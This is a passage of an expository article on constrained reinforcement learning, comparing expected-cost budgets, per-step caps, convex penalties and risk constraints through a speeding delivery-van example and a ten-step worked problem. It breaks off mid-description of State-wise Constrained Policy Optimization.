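# Linear budgets, convex penalties and risk limits in constrained reinforcement learning

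## What is being limited, and where cost can pile up

Constrained reinforcement learning trains an agent to earn as much reward as it can while keeping a separately measured cost within a limit. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent takes an action, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts its behaviour by trial and error to increase its total reward. The constrained version adds a second number, the cost, that measures how much unwanted behaviour occurred at that step. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, argue that for many applications it is easier to state a reward and a constraint separately than to design one reward that produces the right behaviour. Their example is an industrial robot arm that might damage the plant or hurt people nearby while learning to assemble a product.

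Suppose an agent drives a delivery van, and each step lasts one minute. The agent earns a reward for every parcel it delivers, and its cost at each step is the number of km/h by which it exceeds the speed limit. An episode is a ten-hour shift, or 600 steps. The owner sets a budget of 60 for the total cost per shift. The agent would use up this budget exactly by driving 1 km/h over the limit for an hour, or 60 km/h over the limit for one minute.

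### The formal model

The usual formal model is the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. Its standard reference is Eitan Altman's 1999 book of that name. The description by its publisher, Routledge, mentions delay, loss and throughput as objectives, and one chapter works through a queue with a single server. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, use a version with episodes of limited length, which consists of

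$$(\mathcal S,\ \mathcal A,\ P,\ r,\ c,\ \rho_0,\ H,\ d).$$

Here $\mathcal S$ is the set of states (where the van is, how heavy the traffic is, which parcels remain) and $\mathcal A$ the set of actions. $P$ gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and action. The functions $r$ and $c$ assign a reward and a nonnegative cost to each step, $\rho_0$ is the distribution of starting states, $H$ is the maximum number of steps, and $d$ is the budget. A policy $\pi$ gives the probability of each action in each state. One run of the policy produces an episode with totals $R=\sum_t r_t$ and $C=\sum_t c_t$, and the agent's problem is

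$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb E_\pi[R]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb E_\pi[C]\le d.$$

The symbol $\mathbb E_\pi$ means an average over the random starting state, the environment's random responses and the policy's random choices. Achiam and colleagues work with endless episodes and several costs, each with its own limit. They also discount, multiplying a cost at step $t$ by $\gamma^t$, with $\gamma$ below 1. Later costs therefore count for less, but at any given step the discounted cost is still proportional to the original cost. The formulas below omit discounting.

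The constraint $\mathbb E_\pi[C]\le d$ is the expected cumulative constraint. It also goes by the name of linear constraint, for a reason that Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta (2020), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs*, derive in a few lines. Let $q_t(s,a)$ be the probability that at step $t$ the agent is in state $s$ and takes action $a$. These probabilities together form the policy's occupancy measure. Because the expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations,

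$$\mathbb E_\pi[C]=\sum_{t,s,a} q_t(s,a)\,c_t(s,a).$$

Each state-action pair contributes its frequency times its cost to the sum. The sum therefore doesn't depend on whether two costly minutes were consecutive or even in the same shift. Because the sum is linear in the frequencies, standard linear programming can solve small CMDPs, which is part of the constraint's appeal.

### Three ways for cost to concentrate

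Researchers use phrases such as "safe on average" for at least three different situations, and fixing one often does not fix the others.

Cost can concentrate in a short burst within an episode, as in the 60 km/h sprint. Common test tasks allow this. In the tasks that Tetteh and Fleming took from Safety-Gymnasium, a collection of simulated robot problems, an episode lasts up to 1,000 steps and has a total cost budget of 25, with no limit on any single step. In the running tasks, the cost is 1 at every step on which the robot exceeds a speed threshold and 0 otherwise. A robot can therefore exceed the threshold on 25 steps and stay within the budget, whether those steps are consecutive or scattered.

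A few episodes can also account for most of the cost. Tetteh and Fleming give the example of a policy that incurs no cost in 90 out of 100 episodes and a cost of 100 in each of the other 10. Its mean cost is 10, well within the budget of 25, but the cost in one episode out of ten is four times the budget. They also found this pattern in policies they trained with Achiam and colleagues' Constrained Policy Optimization algorithm. On a navigation task among hazards, these policies had a mean cost of 19, while the worst tenth of their episodes averaged 139.

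The third place is training itself. A learning agent changes its policy as it goes, so some stretches of training are over budget and others under it. Write $J_k$ for the expected episode cost of the policy in use during episode $k$. One can score the learner's overspending over $K$ episodes in two ways:

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}(J_k-d)\qquad\text{or}\qquad \sum_{k=1}^{K}[J_k-d]_+ ,\qquad [x]_+=\max\{x,0\}.$$

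The left-hand sum is signed, so an episode below budget subtracts from it. The right-hand sum adds up clipped violations, which count as zero when the policy meets the limit. Efroni and colleagues drew attention to the gap between them and named it "cancellation of errors". Pandit, Ganguly and Ghosh (2026), in *Cancellation-Free Constrained SquareCB for Safe Controller Selection*, show how wide it can get. Suppose the excess over budget alternates between $+\epsilon$ and $-\epsilon$ for $T$ rounds. The signed sum never rises above $\epsilon$, however long the run, while the clipped sum grows to $\epsilon T/2$. (Their setting is simpler than a full CMDP: in each round the learner makes one choice, such as which controller will fly a drone for the coming episode.)

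Many practical algorithms can produce this kind of alternation. They penalize each unit of cost by a weight $\lambda$, the Lagrange multiplier, which they raise after the policy exceeds the budget and lower after it stays under. The policy can then swing back and forth around the budget. Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024), in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*, attribute the cancellations to these oscillations rather than to loose proofs, and observed them in small simulations. They point out that driving overly safely in the next episode does not make up for crashing a vehicle into a wall. Zuo, Wang and He (2026), in *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs*, add the example of automated anaesthesia, where a few severe breaches may do irreversible harm. Guarantees on the signed sum are still common. The main result of *Rate-Optimal Algorithm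 for Adversarial Linear CMDPs* (2026) allows violations to cancel across episodes, though a modified algorithm in its appendix rules this out.

Even the clipped sum covers only the third kind of concentration, because each $J_k$ is already an average over the episodes that policy $k$ might produce. A learner that used the policy with 90 zero-cost episodes and 10 costly ones throughout training would have $J_k=10$ for every $k$, so its clipped violation against a budget of 25 would be zero.

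### Where the nonlinearity sits

A linear rule gives every unit of cost the same weight, so sixty units count the same whether they occur together or apart. To detect concentration, a constraint must apply a nonlinear function, such as a cap, square or threshold, before averaging removes the difference. The kind of concentration it can detect depends on the stage at which it applies that function.

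Three vans with different speeding patterns illustrate this. The steady van exceeds the limit by 1 km/h for 60 random minutes of every shift. The sprint van exceeds it by 60 km/h for one random minute of every shift. Each shift, the bad-day van has a one in ten chance of driving 1 km/h over the limit for all 600 minutes, and otherwise it never speeds. All three have an expected cost of 60 per shift, so the linear constraint does not distinguish between them.

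In the table, $\ell$ is a cap on one step's cost, $\varphi$ and $\Phi$ are convex functions such as the square, $\beta$ and $\delta$ are tolerances, and $\alpha$ is the fraction of episodes that counts as the worst. Conditional value at risk, $\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha$, is the average cost of those worst episodes.

| Constraint | In one line | The nonlinear function acts on | Concentration it can detect |
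|---|---|---|---|
| Expected cumulative | $\mathbb E[C]\le d$ | nothing | none |
| Per-step limit | $c_t\le \ell$ for every $t$ | each step's cost | within an episode: single steps above the cap |
| Convex penalty inside the sum | $\max\ \mathbb E[R-\lambda\sum_t \varphi(c_t)]$ | each step's cost | within an episode: large single steps |
| Convex function of the total | $\mathbb E[\Phi(C)]\le\beta$ | the episode total | across episodes |
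| Chance constraint | $\Pr(C>d)\le\delta$ | the episode total, as a threshold | across episodes: how many overspend, not by how much |
| CVaR constraint | $\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C)\le d$ | the distribution over episodes | across episodes, including the size of the worst |
| Hard budget | $\Pr(C\le d)=1$ | the episode total, as a threshold | across episodes: any overspending |
| Convex function of average behaviour | $f(q)\le 0$ | the occupancy measure | cost that gathers in the same states or steps on average |
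| Clipped sum over training | $\sum_k[J_k-d]_+$ small | each policy's expected total | across training |

**Each step's cost.** A cap of 10 km/h on every minute excludes the sprint van and admits the other two. Squaring each minute's cost before adding gives an expected sum of 3,600 for the sprint van and 60 for both the steady van and the bad-day van, whose individual minutes are all mild. Yuan and Lamperski (2018), in *Online convex optimization for cumulative constraints*, used such a penalty for a learner that picks one point per round. They bounded the sum of squared clipped violations, $\sum_t([g(x_t)]_+)^2$, whereas earlier work bounded the plain sum, $\sum_t g(x_t)$. Clipping stops good rounds from offsetting bad ones, and squaring makes one large violation count for more than several small ones with the same total.

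Functions of this type ignore the order of costs, so ten moderately costly minutes in a row count the same as ten spread over the day. Only a limit on a window of several steps would distinguish the two cases. These functions also depend on how the designer measured cost. If the cost is always 0 or 1, as in the Safety-Gymnasium running tasks, then $c_t^2=c_t$ and squaring has no effect.

Squaring the episode total instead of each step's cost reverses the verdicts. The expected square is 3,600 for both the steady van and the sprint van, and 36,000 for the bad-day van. In *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria*, Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2015) mention an older measure of this sort, the exponential risk $\tfrac1\gamma\mathbb E[\exp(\gamma C)]$, in which $\gamma$ sets the degree of caution and is often hard to choose. A chance constraint replaces the curve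 with a jump at the budget, so it limits the probability of overspending but not the amount. The bad-day van overspends with probability 0.1 whether its bad shifts cost 61 or 600.

A hard budget allows no such shifts. Jiang, Mai and colleagues (2023) illustrate it in *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* with an electric car that must not run out of charge before it reaches a charging station. *Saute RL* (2022) describes the hard budget as much stronger than limits on the average or on CVaR. This is right for a given budget, since $\mathbb E[C]\le \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C)\le \max C$. But the hard budget is stronger only in how it treats variation between episodes, so the sprint van, which spends exactly 60 on every shift, satisfies all three limits.

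**The distribution over episodes.** Unlike the previous group, CVaR can't be calculated by applying a fixed function to each episode's total, because whether a shift belongs to the worst tenth depends on all the other shifts the policy might produce. With $\alpha=0.1$, the CVaR is 60 for the steady and sprint vans and 600 for the bad-day van. Chow and colleagues, however, use $\alpha$ for a confidence level, so their 0.9 corresponds to 0.1 in the table. Jiang and colleagues call the constraint $\mathbb E[(C-d)_+]\le\beta$ CVaR, but it doesn't involve a worst fraction and belongs in the table's row for convex functions of the total.

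**Long-run average behaviour.** A designer can also average behaviour first, then apply a convex penalty or constraint to the average. *Reward is enough for convex MDPs* (2021) studies how to find a policy whose occupancy measure minimises a convex function. *Reinforcement Learning with Convex Constraints* (2019) requires that the expected discounted sum of a vector of measurements lie in a convex set. Both formulations are nonlinear, but neither necessarily penalises uneven spending. For example, the steady van and the bad-day van each spend a tenth of their minutes at 1 km/h over the limit. If the state doesn't record the morning's draw or earlier speeding, the two vans have the same occupancy measure, so no function of that measure can distinguish them.

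In *Challenging Common Assumptions in Convex Reinforcement Learning*, Mutti, De Santi and colleagues (2022) state that for a convex function $F$, the value at the average never exceeds the average of the values, $F(\mathbb E[x])\le\mathbb E[F(x)]$, and that averaging first discards information about how each batch of episodes performed. They are concerned with cases such as a trading strategy that someone will run only once, for which an average over hypothetical repetitions is of little use. When $F$ is linear, the two sides are equal, so for the expected cumulative constraint it does not matter whether we average before or after applying $F$.

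Some limits that look like per-step limits belong here too. The condition $\mathbb E[c_t]\le\ell$ for every $t$ caps the cost of each minute averaged across shifts. The sprint van's 60 km/h, spread over 600 equally likely minutes, averages 0.1 per minute, the same as for the other two vans. The condition could distinguish the sprint van from the others only if it sprinted at the same minute every day. *State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* (2023) aims to satisfy a cost limit at every step but describes the resulting protection as a bound on the expected cost at each state, so the wording of a per-step guarantee needs a close look.

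### How existing taxonomies line up

Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, list seven common formulations. Three bound the expected total cost, the expected number of visits to unsafe states, or the expected cost at each step. One bounds the probability of ever entering an unsafe state. The other three must hold with probability one, and they cap the total cost, the cost at each step with a fixed limit, or the cost at each step with a limit that varies. CVaR and convex penalties are not among the seven. Their chance constraint also differs from the one in the table, because it limits the probability of entering a forbidden region, for any length of time, rather than the probability of exceeding the budget. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the same type, requiring the agent to stay in a safe set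 for the whole episode with probability at least $1-\delta$, and notes that this is not equivalent to a limit on expected cumulative cost.

Wachi and colleagues divide their list by whether a constraint holds on average or almost surely. *Constrained Multiagent Markov Decision Processes* (de Nijs, Walraven and colleagues, 2021), a survey of planning for many agents that share a resource, similarly separates soft from hard constraints, and it also separates limits at an instant from limits on a budget. The power that wind and solar plants can supply at a given moment is an instantaneous limit, and a fixed sum for maintenance is a budget limit. This second division matters more for bursts, because a hard budget of 60 and a hard cap of 10 km/h per minute both hold almost surely but give opposite results for the sprint van and the bad-day van.

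One of the survey's lemmas might seem to close that gap, since it rewrites a hard budget as a limit on every step. Without discounting, the total stays within $d$ exactly when

$$c_t\ \le\ d-\sum_{t'<t}c_{t'}\qquad\text{for every } t,$$

so that each step's cost must fit within the slack, the part of the budget not yet spent. The cap in this formula moves, though. At the start of a shift it equals the full 60, and it stays there for as long as the van obeys the speed limit. The sprint van can wait until any minute it likes and spend the whole amount at once.

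## The case for a limit on expected total cost

*CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) calls the limit on expected total cost the most widely adopted approach in safe reinforcement learning, although the limit treats the sprint van and the steady van alike. Much of its appeal is mathematical. The agent's problem remains almost as easy as ordinary reinforcement learning, and a single weight applies to every unit of cost. Because that weight is the same at every step, an optimal agent can use its whole budget in one step.

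### A linear programme over frequencies

Altman (1999), in *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, worked out which occupancy measures a policy can produce. This reduced the agent's problem to a linear programme, in which one maximises a weighted sum subject to linear equations and inequalities. For an episode of $H$ steps, numbered from 0, and the frequencies $q_t(s,a)$ defined earlier, the programme is

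$$
\begin{aligned}
\max_{q\ge 0}\quad & \sum_{t,s,a} q_t(s,a)\,r_t(s,a)\\
\text{subject to}\quad & \sum_a q_0(s,a)=\rho_0(s)\quad\text{for every } s,\\
& \sum_a q_{t+1}(s',a)=\sum_{s,a}P(s'\mid s,a)\,q_t(s,a)\quad\text{for every } s' \text{ and } t,\\
& \sum_{t,s,a} q_t(s,a)\,c_t(s,a)\le d .
\end{aligned}
$$

The unknowns are the frequencies, not the policy. The first equation fixes the starting states. The second makes the probability of arriving in a state equal the probability that flows into it from the step before. The last line is the budget. Müller and colleagues use frequencies of this kind, one set per step, while Zheng and Ratliff (2020), in *Constrained Upper Confidence Reinforcement Learning*, write the version for an endless task, where the unknowns are long-run averages. Either way, one recovers the policy by division:

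$$\pi_t(a\mid s)=\frac{q_t(s,a)}{\sum_{a'}q_t(s,a')}.$$

If the van is in heavy traffic at nine o'clock on 20% of shifts, and is speeding in heavy traffic at nine on 5% of shifts, then the policy is to speed with probability 1/4 when in heavy traffic at nine. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (Castellano, Min and colleagues, 2021) cites a theorem of Altman's that such a policy can do as well as any policy that uses the whole history, so it doesn't need to remember past costs.

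Optimizing over frequencies is easier than optimizing over policies, because expected reward and expected cost are both weighted sums of the frequencies. Expected reward is a more complicated function of the policy, since the probability of reaching a late state depends on the product of the probabilities of many earlier choices. A local improvement to the policy is therefore not guaranteed to lead towards the best solution.

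The programme also shows why a constrained agent may have to choose between actions at random. A linear programme that has an optimal solution has one at a corner of the feasible region, where the number of nonzero unknowns is at most the number of constraints. Here there is one equation for each state at each step, plus the budget. Every state that the agent reaches needs at least one action with nonzero frequency, and the budget constraint allows one more nonzero frequency. So at most one state, at one step, needs a random choice between two actions. Zheng and Ratliff point out that unconstrained problems, by contrast, always have an optimal policy that is deterministic.

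Suppose the van could either obey the speed limit all day or sprint once, at a cost of 60, and the owner's budget were 30. If sprinting increased the reward, the best policy would be to sprint on half of the shifts, chosen at random, and each of those shifts would cost twice the budget.

### One price for every unit of cost

Instead of imposing the budget as a rule, one can charge the agent for each unit of cost. The Lagrangian is the expected reward minus a charge of $\lambda$ per unit of cost over budget:

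$$\mathcal L(\pi,\lambda)=\mathbb E_\pi[R]-\lambda\big(\mathbb E_\pi[C]-d\big)=\mathbb E_\pi\Big[\sum_t (r_t-\lambda c_t)\Big]+\lambda d .$$

For a fixed $\lambda$ the last term is constant, so the problem reduces to ordinary reinforcement learning with reward $r_t-\lambda c_t$ at each step. Wachi and colleagues say the constraint is popular partly because expected cost has the same form as expected reward, so the two combine into one quantity that standard algorithms can maximise.

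The multiplier $\lambda$ is the same at every step, in every state and in every episode. It does not rise when the agent has already incurred a lot of cost that day or incurs a lot at once. An extra unit of cost is worth incurring only if it brings more than $\lambda$ in reward, counting later consequences.

This uniformity depends on discounting reward and cost at the same rate. If the designer discounts reward by $\gamma_r$ per step and cost by $\gamma_c$, the penalty for a unit of cost at step $t$, measured in that step's reward, is $\lambda(\gamma_c/\gamma_r)^t$. With undiscounted reward and $\gamma_c=0.99$, cost at step 100 is penalized only 37% as much as cost at the start, so the agent has a reason to delay incurring cost even if every step offers the same reward.

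Let $V(d)$ be the highest expected reward that the agent can earn with budget $d$. Before each episode, the agent could toss a coin to choose between the best policy for a budget of 20 and the best policy for a budget of 40. Its expected cost would be at most 30 and its expected reward would be halfway between $V(20)$ and $V(40)$, so $V(30)$ is at least the average of the two. The same reasoning applies to any two budgets, so the graph of $V$ is concave, meaning it never bends upwards. At each budget a straight line touches the graph from above, and the right value of $\lambda$ is the slope of that line. This slope is roughly how much expected reward one more unit of budget would add.

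*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019) uses this concavity to prove that the minimum over $\lambda$ of the best Lagrangian value equals the best reward under the budget, provided that some policy has an expected total cost strictly below the budget. Altman (1998), in *Constrained Markov decision processes with total cost criteria*, had already shown this equality for a broad class of problems with countably many states. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) concludes that a constrained problem is no harder than an unconstrained one, apart from the relatively simple search for $\lambda$.

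Many algorithms search by raising and lowering $\lambda$ as described earlier. If $J$ is the current policy's expected cost, the update is

$$\lambda\ \leftarrow\ \max\{0,\ \lambda+\eta\,(J-d)\},$$

where $\eta$ sets the size of the adjustment. As Tetteh and Fleming point out, this update depends only on the gap between mean cost and budget. Two policies with the same mean therefore lead to the same adjustment, however differently they distribute the cost.

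### From Altman's book to current benchmarks

The linear programme requires a finite list of states and known transition probabilities, so it can't be applied directly to a robot with continuously varying joint angles and unknown dynamics. Achiam and colleagues designed Constrained Policy Optimization for this situation, with a neural network as the policy. At each update, the algorithm estimates how small changes to the network would affect expected reward and expected cost. It then computes a new $\lambda$ and makes the change with the highest estimated reward that keeps the estimated cost within budget. A theorem bounds how far an update can overshoot the budget, but the bound contains the factor $1/(1-\gamma)^2$, which is 10,000 for $\gamma=0.99$. In the experiments, the overshoot was smaller than the bound allows.

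In these experiments, simulated robots earned reward either for running in a wide circle while the constraint kept them inside a narrower region, or for collecting apples while avoiding bombs. In the simplest tasks, expected cost settled almost exactly at the limit. The price interpretation predicts this, because an optimal agent uses its whole budget as long as incurring more cost would increase its reward.

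Achiam and colleagues also tried fixing the penalty in advance. In a task where a four-legged robot runs in circles, a penalty coefficient of 1 led to high reward but very high cost, while with a coefficient of 5 the robot never learned to earn reward. This is a good practical argument for setting a budget and letting the algorithm find the coefficient.

Two years later, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei proposed constrained reinforcement learning as the standard formalism for agents that must avoid harm while they learn. They argue that a designer cannot tell before training which penalty corresponds to a given safety requirement. They also argue that, below some level of cost, further reductions usually don't make the system meaningfully safer. A threshold expresses this directly, whereas a fixed penalty keeps rewarding reductions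 below that level.

Ray and colleagues introduced OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), a set of test tasks. In its 18 constrained tasks, robots reach goals, press buttons or push boxes among hazards and fragile objects. By default the cost is 1 at any step with an unsafe interaction and 0 otherwise. They ran episodes of 1,000 steps with an expected cost limit of 25, so the robot could be unsafe on 2.5% of steps on average.

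They compared several algorithms with an unconstrained agent. Two methods that adjust $\lambda$ during training reduced the cost above the limit to 2 to 3% of the unconstrained agent's excess, but kept only 24% and 33% of its reward. Constrained Policy Optimization kept 78% of the reward but also 59% of the excess cost, contrary to the earlier paper's results. So the linear constraint was workable for neural networks but reduced reward considerably, and the simple method of adjusting $\lambda$ enforced it more reliably.

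The limit of 25 has since become a convention. Ray and colleagues used it in their experiments but left the choice of threshold to the designer of each system. Tomilin and colleagues still count a policy as safe if its mean episode cost is below 25, and *Reachability-Aware Diffusion Policy Optimization* (2026) uses the same budget on ten tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, the successor to Safety Gym. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a method that works with costs at each step, so it converts the benchmark's budget $d$ into a per-step threshold of $d(1-\gamma)$. A shared budget makes algorithms easy to compare, but it doesn't show whether the total is the right thing to limit.

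### Ten steps and a budget of ten

A small example shows what the single price does to the timing of cost. An episode has ten steps and the agent has a budget of 10. It can incur any cost $x_t$ between 0 and 10 at each step. A unit of cost buys a reward of 1 in each of the first nine steps and 1.1 in the tenth. Nothing is random, so the expected total is simply the total, and the agent's problem is

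$$\max_{0\le x_t\le 10}\ \sum_{t=1}^{9}x_t+1.1\,x_{10}\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad \sum_{t=1}^{10}x_t\le 10 .$$

Even spending puts one unit in each step and earns $9+1.1=10.1$. Moving one unit from the first step to the tenth leaves the total cost unchanged and raises the reward by 0.1. Each further unit moved to the tenth step adds another 0.1, because the reward per unit there does not fall as more is spent. The agent should therefore spend all 10 units in the tenth step, which earns 11.0.

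A premium of 10% in one step is thus enough to make the agent concentrate its whole budget there, and so is a premium of 0.1%, although concentrating raises the reward by 0.9 in the first case and only 0.009 in the second. If the reward rate were exactly 1 in all ten steps, every way of dividing the budget would yield 10 and the agent would have no reason to prefer a burst. The linear constraint itself neither favours nor resists bursts, so even the slightest difference in reward determines how the agent divides its budget.

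The Lagrangian gives the same answer. With multiplier $\lambda$, a unit of cost yields a net $1-\lambda$ in each of the first nine steps and $1.1-\lambda$ in the tenth. If $\lambda$ is below 1, the agent spends the maximum in every step, for a total of 100. If $\lambda$ is between 1 and 1.1, it spends 10 in the tenth step and nothing elsewhere, which is the optimum. Above 1.1 it spends nothing. *Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2026) bounds $\lambda$ by considering a policy that leaves slack, and the same argument confirms the upper end of this range. An idle agent earns 0 and leaves 10 units unused, so $\lambda$ cannot exceed $(11-0)/10=1.1$.

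Total cost falls from 100 to 10, and then to 0, as the penalty per unit of cost rises past two nearby values. Such jumps may help explain why Achiam and colleagues found it hard to choose a fixed penalty.

A limit on expected total cost also counts a unit of cost the same in every episode. Suppose that each unit of cost in the tenth step earns a reward of 1.1 on half of the days (the good days) and 1 on the others, that a unit in any other step always earns 1, and that the agent knows each morning which kind of day it is. It could use 10 units every day, all in the tenth step on good days and in any steps on the others. Or it could use 20 units on each good day, half of them in the tenth step, and none on the other days. Both plans have an expected cost of 10 and an expected reward of 10.5, so neither the constraint nor the reward favors the more even plan.

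### When spending spreads out

The example assumes that each unit of cost yields the same reward, however many units the agent has already incurred in that step. The van fits this assumption if its reward is the distance it covers. Driving 60 km/h over the limit for one minute gains one kilometre, and so does driving 1 km/h over for an hour. A briefly empty road or a slightly more urgent delivery would then be enough to make the one-minute sprint the better choice.

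Often, though, the first units of cost are the most useful. Speeding helps a van that is late and does little for one that has caught up with its schedule. Let $r_t(x)$ be the reward from spending $x$ at step $t$, and suppose that it has diminishing returns, so that its slope $r_t'(x)$ falls as $x$ grows. At price $\lambda$ the agent maximises $r_t(x)-\lambda x$ separately at each step, which gives

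$$r_t'(x_t)=\lambda$$

at every step where it spends something but less than the maximum. If one step had a higher marginal value than another, the agent could gain by moving some cost to it, and the move would lower that step's marginal value. Such moves stop paying once the marginal values are equal. At a step where even the first sliver of cost is worth less than $\lambda$, the agent spends nothing.

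How far the spending spreads depends on how quickly returns diminish. If $r_t(x)=a_t x^p$, with $a_t=1$ in the first nine steps and $1.1$ in the tenth, the condition above makes $x_t$ proportional to $a_t^{1/(1-p)}$. Spending one unit per step still earns 10.1 for every $p$.

| Exponent $p$ | Cost in the tenth step | Cost in each other step | Best reward | Reward if all 10 units go in the tenth step |
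|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no diminishing returns) | 10 | 0 | 11.00 | 11.00 |
| 0.99 | 9.99 | under 0.001 | 10.75 | 10.75 |
| 0.9 | 2.24 | 0.86 | 10.15 | 8.74 |
| 0.5 (square root) | 1.19 | 0.98 | 10.10 | 3.48 |

With the square root, the optimal allocation is almost even across steps, and a full burst would lose about two thirds of the reward. At $p=0.99$, returns still diminish, but the agent puts almost everything into one step. Diminishing returns prevent a burst only if they are strong relative to the premium.

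If violations have increasing returns, an agent has good reason to make one large violation instead of many small ones, even when all steps are alike. For example, a driver must go fast enough to overtake a lorry, and ten separate minutes at 1 km/h over the limit may never be enough.

### Efficient if harm adds up

A defender of the linear constraint can accept all of this. Suppose harm is additive, meaning that each unit of cost does the same damage regardless of when it occurs or what else happens around it. The burst and the even plan then do equal harm, and the burst earns 0.9 more. Requiring even spending would give up that reward without reducing harm. Concentrating the cost can even reduce harm, because an agent that needs a reward of only 10.1 can earn it in the tenth step with 9.2 units of cost instead of 10.

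For some costs, only the total matters. The fragile objects in Safety Gym are vases, and ten broken vases are the same loss whether they break together or over a day. Ray and colleagues use a version of this premise to justify scoring a training run by its average cost per step, writing that "equal sums of costs typically correspond to equal amounts of safety risk". They also admit that a run whose cost swings widely can have the same average as a steady run and still be clearly less desirable.

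The defender can also say that the premise is about the cost function, which the designer can choose. If one minute at 60 km/h over the limit is a thousand times as dangerous as one minute at 1 km/h over, it should be assigned a thousand times the cost. The expected total would then measure danger correctly, and the sprint would use up the budget much sooner. Ray and colleagues likewise think that well-designed cost functions can constrain a vast range of behaviour.

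A very small budget can also give strong protection. Wachi and colleagues describe an inequality showing that the probability of ever entering an unsafe state is at most the expected number of steps spent in unsafe states. If each such step costs 1, a budget of 0.01 ensures that at least 99% of episodes contain no unsafe step and therefore no burst. The inequality is useless for the usual budget of 25, since a probability can't exceed 1.

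The main objection is that an isolated dangerous action can pass unnoticed. Tomashevskiy (2026), in *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, argues that a policy can meet an expected budget and still behave unsafely in short bursts, which is unacceptable where a single manoeuvre can cause failure. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning for robots and other machines, also concludes that expected-cost constraints cannot certify that an individual action is safe. The ten-step example supports this objection, since both plans total 10 and checking only the total would not distinguish them.

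This shows what the constraint permits, but not how often agents trained under an expected budget produce bursts. Tomashevskiy's experiments do not measure that frequency, because they compare a driving agent with and without a filter that blocks unsafe actions. Tetteh and Fleming measured high tail costs over whole episodes, so their results do not settle the question either.

The two sides agree on the arithmetic but disagree about whether ten units of cost at once are as harmful as ten units spread over time. Redesigning the cost function answers the objection only if the designer knows how harm grows with the size of a violation and can measure that size. The standard benchmarks often leave size out of the cost. In the Safety-Gymnasium running tasks, for example, a robot already over the speed threshold can go faster at no extra cost. In some CRAX tasks, by contrast, cost grows with how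 deep the robot enters a hazard or how far it rises above a height limit. Some harm also depends on a sequence of steps, such as damage from heat that builds up in a motor. A cost function of the current state and action can capture this only if the state records the relevant history.

Even with an accurate cost function, the agent can take any action if it does so rarely enough to stay within the budget. Suppose the designer assigns a cost of 1,000 to a manoeuvre that could kill someone. Under an expected budget of 10, the agent may perform it in one episode out of a hundred, and it will do so if the manoeuvre earns enough reward.

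## The case for limits on every step or short window

Supporters of per-step limits argue that earlier good behaviour never justifies a dangerous step. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a self-driving car cannot risk a collision to shorten a journey. *State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* gives the example of a robot that holds a glass and may let go only when the glass rests on a stable surface. Letting go too early even once could break the glass, however careful the robot had been before.

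In *MDPO*, Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2026) train simulated robot hands under both a budget and a per-step limit, because they distinguish two kinds of violation. Excessive joint motion is tolerable now and then if the total stays bounded, but a hazardous finger position is unacceptable at any step.

Setting a cap also takes less knowledge than redesigning the cost function, because the designer only needs to know the largest violation acceptable in any single step, not how harm grows across all sizes of violation. But the cost must still measure the size of each violation. If it is always 0 or 1, a cap below 1 bans every violation and a cap of 1 or more bans none.

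### Ten steps with a cap

In the ten-step example, where a unit of cost earns 1.1 in the last step and 1 in the others, the budget alone led the agent to spend all 10 units at the end. Now add a cap $\ell$ on each step's cost:

$$\max\ \sum_{t=1}^{9}x_t+1.1\,x_{10}\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad \sum_{t=1}^{10}x_t\le 10,\quad 0\le x_t\le \ell .$$

With a cap of 1, the agent can use its whole budget only by spending one unit in every step, which earns 10.1. With a cap of 2, it spends 2 units in the tenth step and the other 8 earlier, which earns $2.2+8=10.2$. For any cap between 1 and 10, the best reward is $10+0.1\ell$, so each extra unit of cap adds 0.1 to the reward. A cap of 1 keeps the total within 10 by itself, so the budget is redundant. A tighter cap prevents the agent from using its whole budget. At $\ell=0.5$, for example, it can spend only 5 units and earns 5.05.

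The cap limits how much the agent can spend in each step of a burst, but not how long the burst lasts. Under a cap of 2, the first nine steps give the same reward, so the agent may do nothing for five steps and then spend 2 in each of the last five. It can still save up, but it needs at least five steps to spend what it has saved.

Here the cap of 1 reduces reward by only 0.9 compared with the full burst. The loss can be much larger when using the budget in one step earns far more than spreading it out. If a unit in the tenth step earned 5 instead of 1.1, the burst would earn 50, while the best plan would earn 18 under a cap of 2 and 14 under a cap of 1. If an action has value only above a certain size, as when the van must go fast enough to overtake a lorry, a low cap rules it out. Wachi and colleagues accept this kind of loss as usual when constraints must hold with certainty, and advise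 choosing a formulation according to the level of safety the task needs.

### Learning from the worst step so far

Per-step limits are harder to train with than a budget. An episode of 1,000 steps has 1,000 limits, and *State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* estimates that the computation needed to handle them separately grows almost with the cube of the number of steps. Pooling the violations under a single penalty weight is simpler, but Zhang and colleagues argue that it tends to make the agent too cautious in safe states and leave it unsafe in hazardous ones. A neural network can instead set a different weight in each state, but this tends to make training oscillate, because the weights lag behind changes in the policy and an overshoot in one state spreads to similar states. Safe states near a hazard can then get too high a weight. To reduce the oscillation, Zhang and colleagues add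 an immediate penalty for violations and train the network towards a target weight computed in advance.

*State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* instead reduces all the limits to one. The algorithm adds to the state a number $M_t$, the highest cost of any step so far in the episode, and charges the agent only when a step sets a new record:

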